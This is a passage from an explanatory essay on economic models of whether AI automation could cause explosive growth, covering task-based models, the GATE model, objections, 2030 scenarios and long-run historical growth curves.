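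Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does 20 per cent of the tasks in hardware research. At first, a 1 per cent increase in AI's work raises total research by 0.2 per cent, and hardware alone brings the sum to 1. If AI then does ten times as much work on each of its tasks while people do as much as before on theirs, another 1 per cent increase raises total research by only 0.024 per cent, and the sum falls to 0.12. For the sum to stay at 1, AI would by then have to do about 71 per cent of the tasks.

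Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion as long as automation spreads fast enough. An economy could therefore pass a low threshold, such as 13 per cent, start to accelerate, and then slow down again if the remaining tasks proved hard to automate. Such tasks are the weak links at the centre of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

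How quickly automation spreads depends partly on how much people invest in it. Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) includes that investment decision and has three connected parts. In the first, investors pay for chips and for research that improves chips and software. In the second, larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks, while the rest of the computing power runs AI workers on those tasks. In the third, people, AI workers and other capital produce output, some of which goes into more chips.

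In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximize the value people get from their consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much computing it will take to automate each task. The model also assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task, so it can't provide evidence that full automation is possible.

Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, report growth of more than 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth becomes explosive when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent. They had expected weak links to hold growth back more, since σ in the model is about 0.61.

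The formula Tadepalli uses for research helps explain the result. At that σ, unlimited AI labour on 30 per cent of tasks, with people moving to the other 70 per cent, can multiply the economy's total labour by about 2.5. Output could eventually rise by a similar factor. At 20 per cent growth a year, it would reach that level in about five years, so growth could stay high only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

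Potlogea and Ho then tried to make the model less extreme by assuming that investors underrate research and doubt that full automation is possible, and that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent with 40 per cent of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe all of the model's predictions. The standard version predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". It also calls for $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas the Stargate project caused a stir by promising $500 billion. Assuming that research is undervalued and investors are doubtful reduces the initial investment only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't say why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that the world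 may be investing too little, but also that investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

The second possibility deserves a lot of weight. Investment is one of the few things in GATE that we can already compare with reality, and the model's growth comes largely from it, so the model's dates are poor forecasts. The finding that partial automation can raise output a great deal is more secure, because it follows from the value of σ and doesn't depend on anyone spending $25 trillion in a year.

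*GATE* leaves out some factors that would speed up growth in the model, such as any effect of AI on research outside computing. It also leaves out factors that would slow growth, such as shortages of training data. The model doesn't distinguish physical tasks from mental ones either, which makes growth faster, because a robot that lays bricks needs only the computing power to run it.

### Objections and replies

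In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to the idea that AI able to do most or all human work would cause explosive growth. They judge four very unlikely to prevent it: that research will prove unexpectedly hard, that people will insist on human-made goods, that earlier technologies didn't speed up growth, and that physical limits are near. They judge the other five unlikely to prevent it. One of these, that growth will happen but statisticians will miss it, is mostly about measurement, and the remaining four are more serious.

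One objection is that automation may take too long. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12 per cent a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that computing power and software have been improving too quickly for automation to take that long. Even if the hardest tasks needed ten billion times as much training computation as the easiest, they think the transition would take 40 years at most, so growth would average at least 26 per cent a year. Most of the rise would also come at the end, because automating the last essential tasks removes the last bottlenecks. This reply is strong, but only if those tasks can be automated at all.

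Some tasks might remain human because AI systems are too unreliable to work unsupervised. If people have to keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is a third, output can rise about eightfold, and growth is explosive only if that gain arrives in less than eight years. If people keep a tenth of tasks and σ is a half, output can rise a hundredfold, and growth would still be explosive if the gain took 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the first case pessimistic, because most estimates of σ for the US economy are between 0.45 and 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, so they are weak evidence about, for example, how easily more legal research could make up for a shortage of judges.

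These gains also depend on practically unlimited AI labour. If AI adds only nine times as much work as people already do on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-level workers.

A shortage of something that investment can't provide, such as land or energy, could stop growth too. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling all the machines, AI workers included, multiplied output by at least 1.6, because better technology would make up the difference. They note that past growth accelerated about thirtyfold before slow population growth held it back, and a rule of thumb based on that single case gives a 40 per cent chance of a new bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this estimate because the figure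 for today's economy seems to be well above 1.6 and the world still uses far less energy and land than it could.

Regulation could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or limit the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, while governments would have enormous economic and military reasons to abandon them. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also point out that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans. However, Britain was trying to keep its machines from foreigners while its own factories used them freely, so the case is weak evidence about governments that restrict a technology at home because their voters fear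 it.

Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating the objections as separate risks and multiplying their probabilities, because several objections become stronger at once if, for example, σ is low. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work, and that any probability below 20 per cent is unreasonably low.

### How far the models can stretch

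In *The Great Inflection?*, a conversation from 2023, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy discuss the chance that growth would reach about 20 per cent a year and stay there for a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu puts it at 65 per cent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

Clancy's main evidence is that machines have been taking over human work for more than a century while American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year. He explains this with an example in which machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks needed for innovation each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, each of which gets about 1 per cent more workers. If innovation also gets 1 per cent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays the same.

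Besiroglu agrees that an explosion would need automation to speed up or to become complete, and gives a reason to expect this. In the past, engineers had to design a machine for each task and reorganise factories around it. Training an AI system with more computing power can make it better at many tasks at once, with much less human ingenuity.

Clancy accepts that AI could create the feedback the models describe, but he doubts that the models still work so far from the conditions they were built to explain. Economists have to leave most of the economy out of their equations, and they try to leave out things that make little difference. Something that makes little difference when growth is 2 per cent, such as how long it takes to train a workforce or agree on a contract, might matter a great deal at 20 per cent.

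## Economic models in which bottlenecks hold growth down

The models in which growth stays slow use much the same equations as those in which it explodes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest step in at least 200 years of automation. Growth in their model can explode if machines take over all production and all research. Until then, the tasks that people still do can hold output down, to an extent that depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

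### When some tasks become free

If σ is 0.5, tasks combine like the stages of a journey. If the drive to the airport takes a tenth of the travelling time, even an instant drive would shorten the journey by only a tenth. Likewise, if tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, and people do as much of every other task as before, output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its old level.

For other values of σ below 1, the equation for output Y is

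Y^(−k) = the sum, over all tasks, of weight × quantity^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

In competitive markets, each task's share of this sum equals its share of costs. When machines do an unlimited quantity of a task, its term falls to zero. If the free tasks had a cost share of s, the sum falls to (1 − s) times its old value, so output rises to

(1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its old level.

| Cost share of the free tasks | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.8 |
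|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

The first row roughly matches software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. They also assume that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for a third of output. At their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of it free would raise output by just under a fifth.

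These results are very sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cited estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US economy. Making half of all tasks free raises output to 1.8 times its old level at the bottom of that range and to about 100 times at the top.

The formula also assumes that everyone stays in the same job. If people did all the work at first, and those whose tasks become free move to the remaining ones, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). With σ at 0.5, making 90 per cent of tasks free raises output a hundredfold instead of tenfold, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for this case is ten times the one in the table. How far output rises therefore depends both on σ and on how well workers can do the remaining jobs, for example how well former programmers can work as nurses or electricians.

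### Evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as low as 0.3. The first comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Nearly all of them find an elasticity below 1, and one review puts the average at 0.3. When wages rise, firms give more tasks to machines, so capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. σ should therefore be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour.

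Second, if σ were above 1, firms would have spent a growing share of income on computing as it became cheaper. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom, but it has since fallen to 3 per cent. These figures come from 2024 or earlier, so they exclude most of the recent spending on data centres.

Neither kind of evidence directly measures, for example, how well additional AI-written software could make up for a shortage of electricians. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5, a value originally estimated for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. The evidence favours a value below 1 but can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7 with much confidence, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

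New production methods could also remove a bottleneck without any change in σ. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as better ways to do them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But some inventions make a task unnecessary. Streaming a film at home requires no projectionist. In the equation, eliminating a task has the same effect as making it free. A superintelligence might find many such methods, but nobody has estimated how many of today's weak links it could avoid this way.

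### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use their model to work out how much of American growth came from automation. A firm replaces workers with a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as they are, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. This gives

TFP growth = improvement from people and other sources + capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people

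For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

The estimate of how much people improved at individual tasks is surprisingly low. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year. But machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, so people could concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this concentration alone accounts for growth of 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 per cent a year, which leaves nothing for people getting better at individual tasks. The productivity data already excluded the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

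They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did but never took over another. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared, because those tasks would have become a trivial part of total costs as machines got better at them, and further improvements would have added almost nothing. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, about half of TFP growth would have been lost in retail and software, and a fifth in the computer industry.

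The 87 per cent figure depends on knowing how many tasks machines took over and when. No statistical office records this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. A plausible list of tasks can still contain systematic errors, even though a language model may well have been trained on more industrial history than a team of research assistants could read. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a bias that all the answers share.

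If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation was important. The result is less sensitive to σ. Even with σ at 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed at least 57 per cent of TFP growth.

### Slow and fast futures

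To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Better ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Growth accelerates, but the tasks people still do slow the acceleration.

In their first version, AI continues the historical pattern of US business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth is 2 per cent a year at the start and reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. (An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put this gain at 19 per cent, and they mark the March 2026 draft as preliminary too.)

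In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As in Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, only the acceleration before that point is meaningful.

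Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work might need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year. Yet in the slow version, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years. If automation continues at its old pace, growth this century therefore depends little on whether machines will ever do everything.

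The slow version is also close to a threshold. As in the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues, a single number determines whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and when it is below 1,

long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

In the slow version of the model, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, growth per person eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, though the economy takes far more than a century to get there. If machines took over an extra tenth of a per cent of the remaining tasks each year, Φ would be about 1 and growth would have no upper limit. The model thus gives little reason to expect growth to stay low forever, but a much better reason to expect slow growth for the next few decades, provided that automation doesn't speed up sharply.

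In these equations, while capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows each year by roughly 0.5 per cent plus 1 ÷ (1 − σ) times the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. With σ at 0.3, growth of 10 per cent a year requires machines to take over about 7 per cent of those tasks each year. Growth of 30 per cent requires about 20 per cent, which would leave people with a third of the tasks they do today after five years. Raising σ to 0.5 reduces these rates to about 5 and 15 per cent.

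Automation has historically advanced at about 1.7 per cent a year, and even in the computer industry the rate was only 4.2 per cent. AI could automate work much faster. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months of 2026. At the computer industry's rate, a change of that size would have taken about seven years. Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, since its staff build the AI and much of their work is code. Still, Jones and Tonetti describe the two versions of their model as extremes, and this example is a good reason to doubt that the faster one is an upper limit.

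Faster automation also helps explain why Potlogea and Ho found such rapid growth in GATE with a σ below 1. Investors in that model spend enough to automate many tasks within a few years.

### Adding up savings task by task

For forecasts of the next few years, economists often use a simpler rule called Hulten's theorem. If AI cuts the cost of a small part of the economy, total productivity rises by roughly that part's share of costs multiplied by the percentage saving. The rule works for any value of σ as long as the changes are small.

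Daron Acemoglu used it in 2024 to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. He estimated that about 20 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within the decade. The tasks they automated would then cost 14.4 per cent less:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

One estimate is that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 per cent in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti recount that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs to this estimate and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

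Some of Acemoglu's inputs are more clearly out of date than others. The share of tasks exposed to AI came from ratings of what 2023 language models could do, and today's systems can do much more. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a separate system for each task. A general AI model can do many tasks without that expense, and models of a given ability keep getting cheaper to run.

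The saving per task has changed less, at least in trials. Acemoglu assumed that AI would save 27 per cent of labour costs, which is 14.4 per cent of total costs. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios in mid-2026 with savings of 26 to 36 per cent, based on field trials and leading firms. They also cite an estimate from conversations with Anthropic's Claude that implies a saving of about 80 per cent. That estimate probably overstates the saving on an average task because it covers conversations in which people chose to use AI, so the lower range is the safer guide to current savings.

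Acemoglu expected companies to automate about 4.6 per cent of all work within ten years. Use of AI is still well below that. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of all work. That figure includes work that people do with AI's help. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's economic effect could still prove right for a while if companies adopt AI slowly, even though AI can now do far more than he assumed. His calculation counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

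### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues start from the same kind of multiplication, but they also let workers change jobs and investors build more machines. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40 per cent of the work on them. The productivity gain is 0.45 in logarithms, which means that each hour of that work produces 57 per cent more. With labour's share of income at 60 per cent, TFP rises by about

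0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3 per cent.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
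| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Even in the modest scenario, TFP rises as much by 2030 as Acemoglu predicts it will over ten years. In the other two scenarios, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP, because AI makes machines and computers more profitable and investors build more of them.

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of human work, which accounts for 18 per cent of all costs. With σ at 0.5, the simple formula for free tasks gives a 22 per cent rise in output if that work became completely free and nothing else changed. Output in the scenario rises by 32 per cent, even though the work becomes only 2.2 times as productive, because displaced workers move to other jobs and investors increase the capital stock by more than half.

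The weak links also affect wages. In the extreme scenario, pay for office and professional work falls 11.5 per cent below what it would have been without AI, while pay for other jobs rises 34 per cent above it. Electricians and nurses earn more because AI hasn't made their work less scarce. This assumes that AI can't do physical work by 2030. Capable robots would ease the bottleneck and remove the reason for the higher pay.

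Research adds very little in any scenario. The model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, and that share follows the same path with or without AI. AI therefore raises research effort only as much as it raises GDP, about a third in the extreme scenario. Because ideas also get harder to find, a lasting increase of that size would eventually raise the level of ideas by only 10 per cent. Most of this gain takes decades, and by 2030 the level is just 0.6 per cent higher.

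Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is likely a lower bound, because better ideas in the model never help AI take over more tasks. To allow for AI that improves itself, users of the model must assume faster progress in AI from the start. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, more than one economist who read an early draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

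This result depends more on the research budget than on diminishing returns. If AI raised research effort tenfold at the start of 2027, and research needed only thinking, ideas would be about 30 per cent above their usual path by 2030 under the diminishing returns that Korinek and colleagues use. That gain is of the same order as everything else in the extreme scenario. The gain would be smaller if experiments or physical work held research back, but a third more research effort is a cautious assumption for a world in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

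Reviewers also disagreed about the range of scenarios. Anthropic reports that some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider it extremely unlikely that AI will push growth in rich countries above 10 per cent a year in the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money on a related claim. They regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that standard growth theory allows output to do the same, but they think double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold at once.

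The following estimates assume fast automation across the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues put cognitive jobs at about 37 per cent of all costs. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs (σ) is 0.5 and all cognitive work became free, output would rise by 60 per cent with everyone else working as before. It would roughly double if the displaced workers all moved to other jobs and did them equally well. Spread over ten years, a doubling would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, bringing the total to just over 9 per cent. A faster transition or more investment would push growth into double digits even without robots, but slow adoption could easily keep it near Moll and Imas's baseline.

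The second assumption is that people go on spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Moll and Imas list several things that might draw spending elsewhere, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because of the person who provides them. If automated industries grow by 50 per cent a year and all others by 2 per cent, the economy grows by about 16 per cent when automated industries receive 30 per cent of spending, but by only 4.4 per cent when falling prices reduce their share to 5 per cent. This is the problem of weak links on the demand side. A higher σ would keep more spending on automated goods, and new products could too. Streaming and video games, for example, already compete with evenings out that depend on other people's work.

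Third, somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total income from work in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Growth would suffer if they neither spent nor invested that income. The model can't show this happening because it doesn't include layoffs reducing spending and causing further layoffs. A shortage of buyers seems more likely to cause a recession during the transition than to hold growth down for 15 years, since firms and governments can also buy the output.

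The fourth assumption on their list is that no AI-driven cyber incidents will destroy economic value. Attacks that destroyed the same share of output every year would lower output but would not affect its growth after the first year. Attacks would have to destroy an extra 2 per cent of output every year, on top of all earlier losses, to bring growth from 12 per cent to below 10 per cent. This seems a less serious obstacle than the others, though a few severe attacks could persuade firms to keep AI out of important systems, which would slow automation.

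The last assumption is that technology grows explosively because AI automates research. This may not be necessary, since growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15.4 per cent even though research makes almost no difference to the wider economy by 2030. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so it assumes very rapid progress in AI, but not in medicine, materials or energy. Double-digit growth for a few years could come entirely from machines doing work that people already know how to do. Sustaining it after AI had taken over most office work would require capable robots, much faster research in other fields, or both.

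## What earlier growth and earlier technologies suggest

Economic models predict slow or explosive growth depending on their assumptions, so history is a useful check on them. Growth in world output has sped up over thousands of years, which suggests that it could speed up again. But electricity and computers each took decades to affect productivity, while American output per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

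### Growth rates over two thousand years

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output back to the year 1. The table gives growth rates based on his estimates. The last row is from David Roodman, who found that output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.01% | more than 5,000 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.15% | 460 |
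| 1500 to 1700 | 0.2% | 350 |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 1820 to 1900 | 1.3% | 53 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 3% | 24 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 |

Before about 1800, nearly all economic growth was growth in population. Most people lived barely above subsistence, so a better plough led to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Since 1820, income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year.

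### Why a growth curve can reach infinity

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled why growth sped up. More people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Better ideas produce more food, and while people live near subsistence, more food means that more children survive. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, then

growth rate of population = constant × population

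Kremer compared this model with population estimates going back a million years. The fit is good until a couple of centuries ago, as a reader noted in a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, counted as one region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by size. This fits the model, but four regions is a very small sample, and they also differed in crops and animals.

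The equation implies that the population becomes infinite by a definite date. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third 250, and so on, so any number of doublings fits into 2,000 years. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated the date from nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and got Friday 13 November 2026.

The precise day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to stop the growth first, according to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, and the population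 growth rate has halved since its peak of 2.1 per cent in 1968.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth. He fits two million years of estimated world output with three "modes": hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each mode, about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson thinks this "weakly suggests" that another mode could begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

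The most recent doubling time is 19 years, and a hundredth of that is about ten weeks. World output in 2019 was about 100 times its level in 1820, so if industry multiplies output by a few hundred, as earlier modes did, it has only one or two doublings left. But this pattern has appeared in just two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson's equations also don't explain what would start a new mode, so they give no particular reason to expect one from AI.

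### Roodman's fitted curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a single curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. The curve comes from the equation

growth rate of output = s × output^B

where s is a constant. Growth is steady if B is zero and speeds up if B is positive. The accompanying paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then makes growth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long. As in Kremer's model, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

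Roodman adds random shocks to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and they greatly affect when output explodes. In one simulated history it explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by the year 5000. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

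The acceleration comes from investing the extra output in every input, including technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The economy can now invest four times as much, so over the next generation it adds four units to the two it has of each input. This triples each input and raises output ninefold.

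The growth models taught to economics students do not produce this result. In the best known of them, Robert Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates however rich the economy becomes. Roodman points out that steady growth in such models is therefore an assumption and not a finding.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because the time new inventions take to spread is enough by itself to prevent it. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. Roodman takes the curve as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could speed up a great deal or shrink. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. This claim is much weaker than the 2047 date and easier to defend.

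### Weak data and steady growth

Nobody measured output in 5000 BCE, so the early figures are mostly rough population estimates multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. Roodman quotes a half-joking admission in a widely used source of population figures that its numbers were occasionally pulled out of the sky.

We can tell that growth sped up without ancient data, as the economist Benjamin Jones points out in a review of Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The average American income is now about 100 times the minimum needed to survive. At 1.7 per cent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 270 years. If incomes had been growing that fast since well before 1750, people in earlier centuries would have been too poor to stay alive.

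This argument doesn't show whether growth sped up gradually, as in Roodman's curve, or jumped during the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's own tests suggest a jump. When the model uses only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95 per cent of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high, even when the model includes the earlier data. The figures since 1990 are all surprisingly low.

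Recent growth is far below what the curve predicts. On a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and should be growing by about 9 per cent now. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026. If we restart the curve from that rate, output reaches infinity in the 2080s instead, and every further year of growth at 3 per cent delays that date by another year.

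Growth per person in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years, which also seems to contradict the curve. Davidson argues that one theory can explain both this steadiness and the long acceleration before it. For most of history, more output meant more people, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant more output. Once richer parents began having fewer children, extra output no longer increased the number of people who could have ideas. Because ideas were also getting harder to find, growth could then only keep pace with the supply of researchers.

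If this is right, AI could restore the missing link, because an economy can spend extra output on more AI systems that do research, just as farming societies turned extra food into more people. The long-run record then supports explosive growth only if AI can do the work of people, including researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. That forecast is subject to the same condition, because the model does not include AI and only extends the past growth curve.

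Roodman questions this explanation because American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. Income growth may have held steady partly because a rising share of people went into research, which can't continue forever.

Other economists doubt that growth is even steady. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If TFP rises by one point a year, it grows by 1 per cent when its level is 100 but by only half a per cent when its level is 200. They find this pattern across countries and periods, and it predicts TFP over long horizons better than steady percentage growth does. If this pattern continues, growth will slow. So accelerating, steady and slowing growth can each fit the past well,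 depending on the period and the measure.

### Ten times faster or three points faster

Davidson also makes the simpler argument that world growth has already risen tenfold, from about 0.3 per cent a year to about 3 per cent, so another tenfold rise, to 30 per cent, would not be unprecedented.

Benjamin Jones objects that the ratio of current to earlier growth depends almost entirely on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03 per cent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. From either starting point, growth has risen by about three percentage points. Another rise of that size would take it to about 6 per cent, and no past rise resembles the 27 points needed to reach 30 per cent.

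Davidson replies that this reasoning would have failed in the past. Someone in 1600 could have seen that growth had risen from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, a gain of about 0.3 percentage points, and concluded that 3 per cent was impossible. Davidson also suggests choosing the starting point only from growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which rules out arbitrarily low rates.

Davidson's example shows that we can't dismiss 30 per cent growth just because it would be new. But neither rule is well supported. We have perhaps two large accelerations to learn from, and no theoretical reason to expect growth rates to rise by constant ratios or constant amounts. Binder's estimate of how quickly factories and robots could double is more informative about whether 30 per cent is possible, because it at least describes how the growth would happen.

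Jones also objects that 25 years of growth at 30 per cent would make people about 700 times as rich, a bigger multiple than the rise from near-starvation to American incomes today. Jones adds that each generation of equipment would be obsolete within a few years. Airlines would have to scrap their planes and pilots' training would lose its value, so both groups would lobby to block whatever replaced them.

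Davidson answers that a lot of growth could come from familiar goods. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level from today's average of about $10,000 would be a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30 per cent. This is a good answer to anyone who can't imagine what all the output would be, but it is less convincing as a way around the need for new infrastructure, because spending at that level includes large houses, private land and other people's time.

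### Dynamos and computers

In 1987 Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A few years later the economic historian Paul David pointed out that this had once been true of the electric dynamo too. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

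David's explanation was the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned heavy overhead shafts that drove all the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine and kept the shafts. Nobody had to shovel coal any more, but the electrical parts were hard to keep running, and many owners stayed with steam, as *On the Dynamo and Email* recounts.

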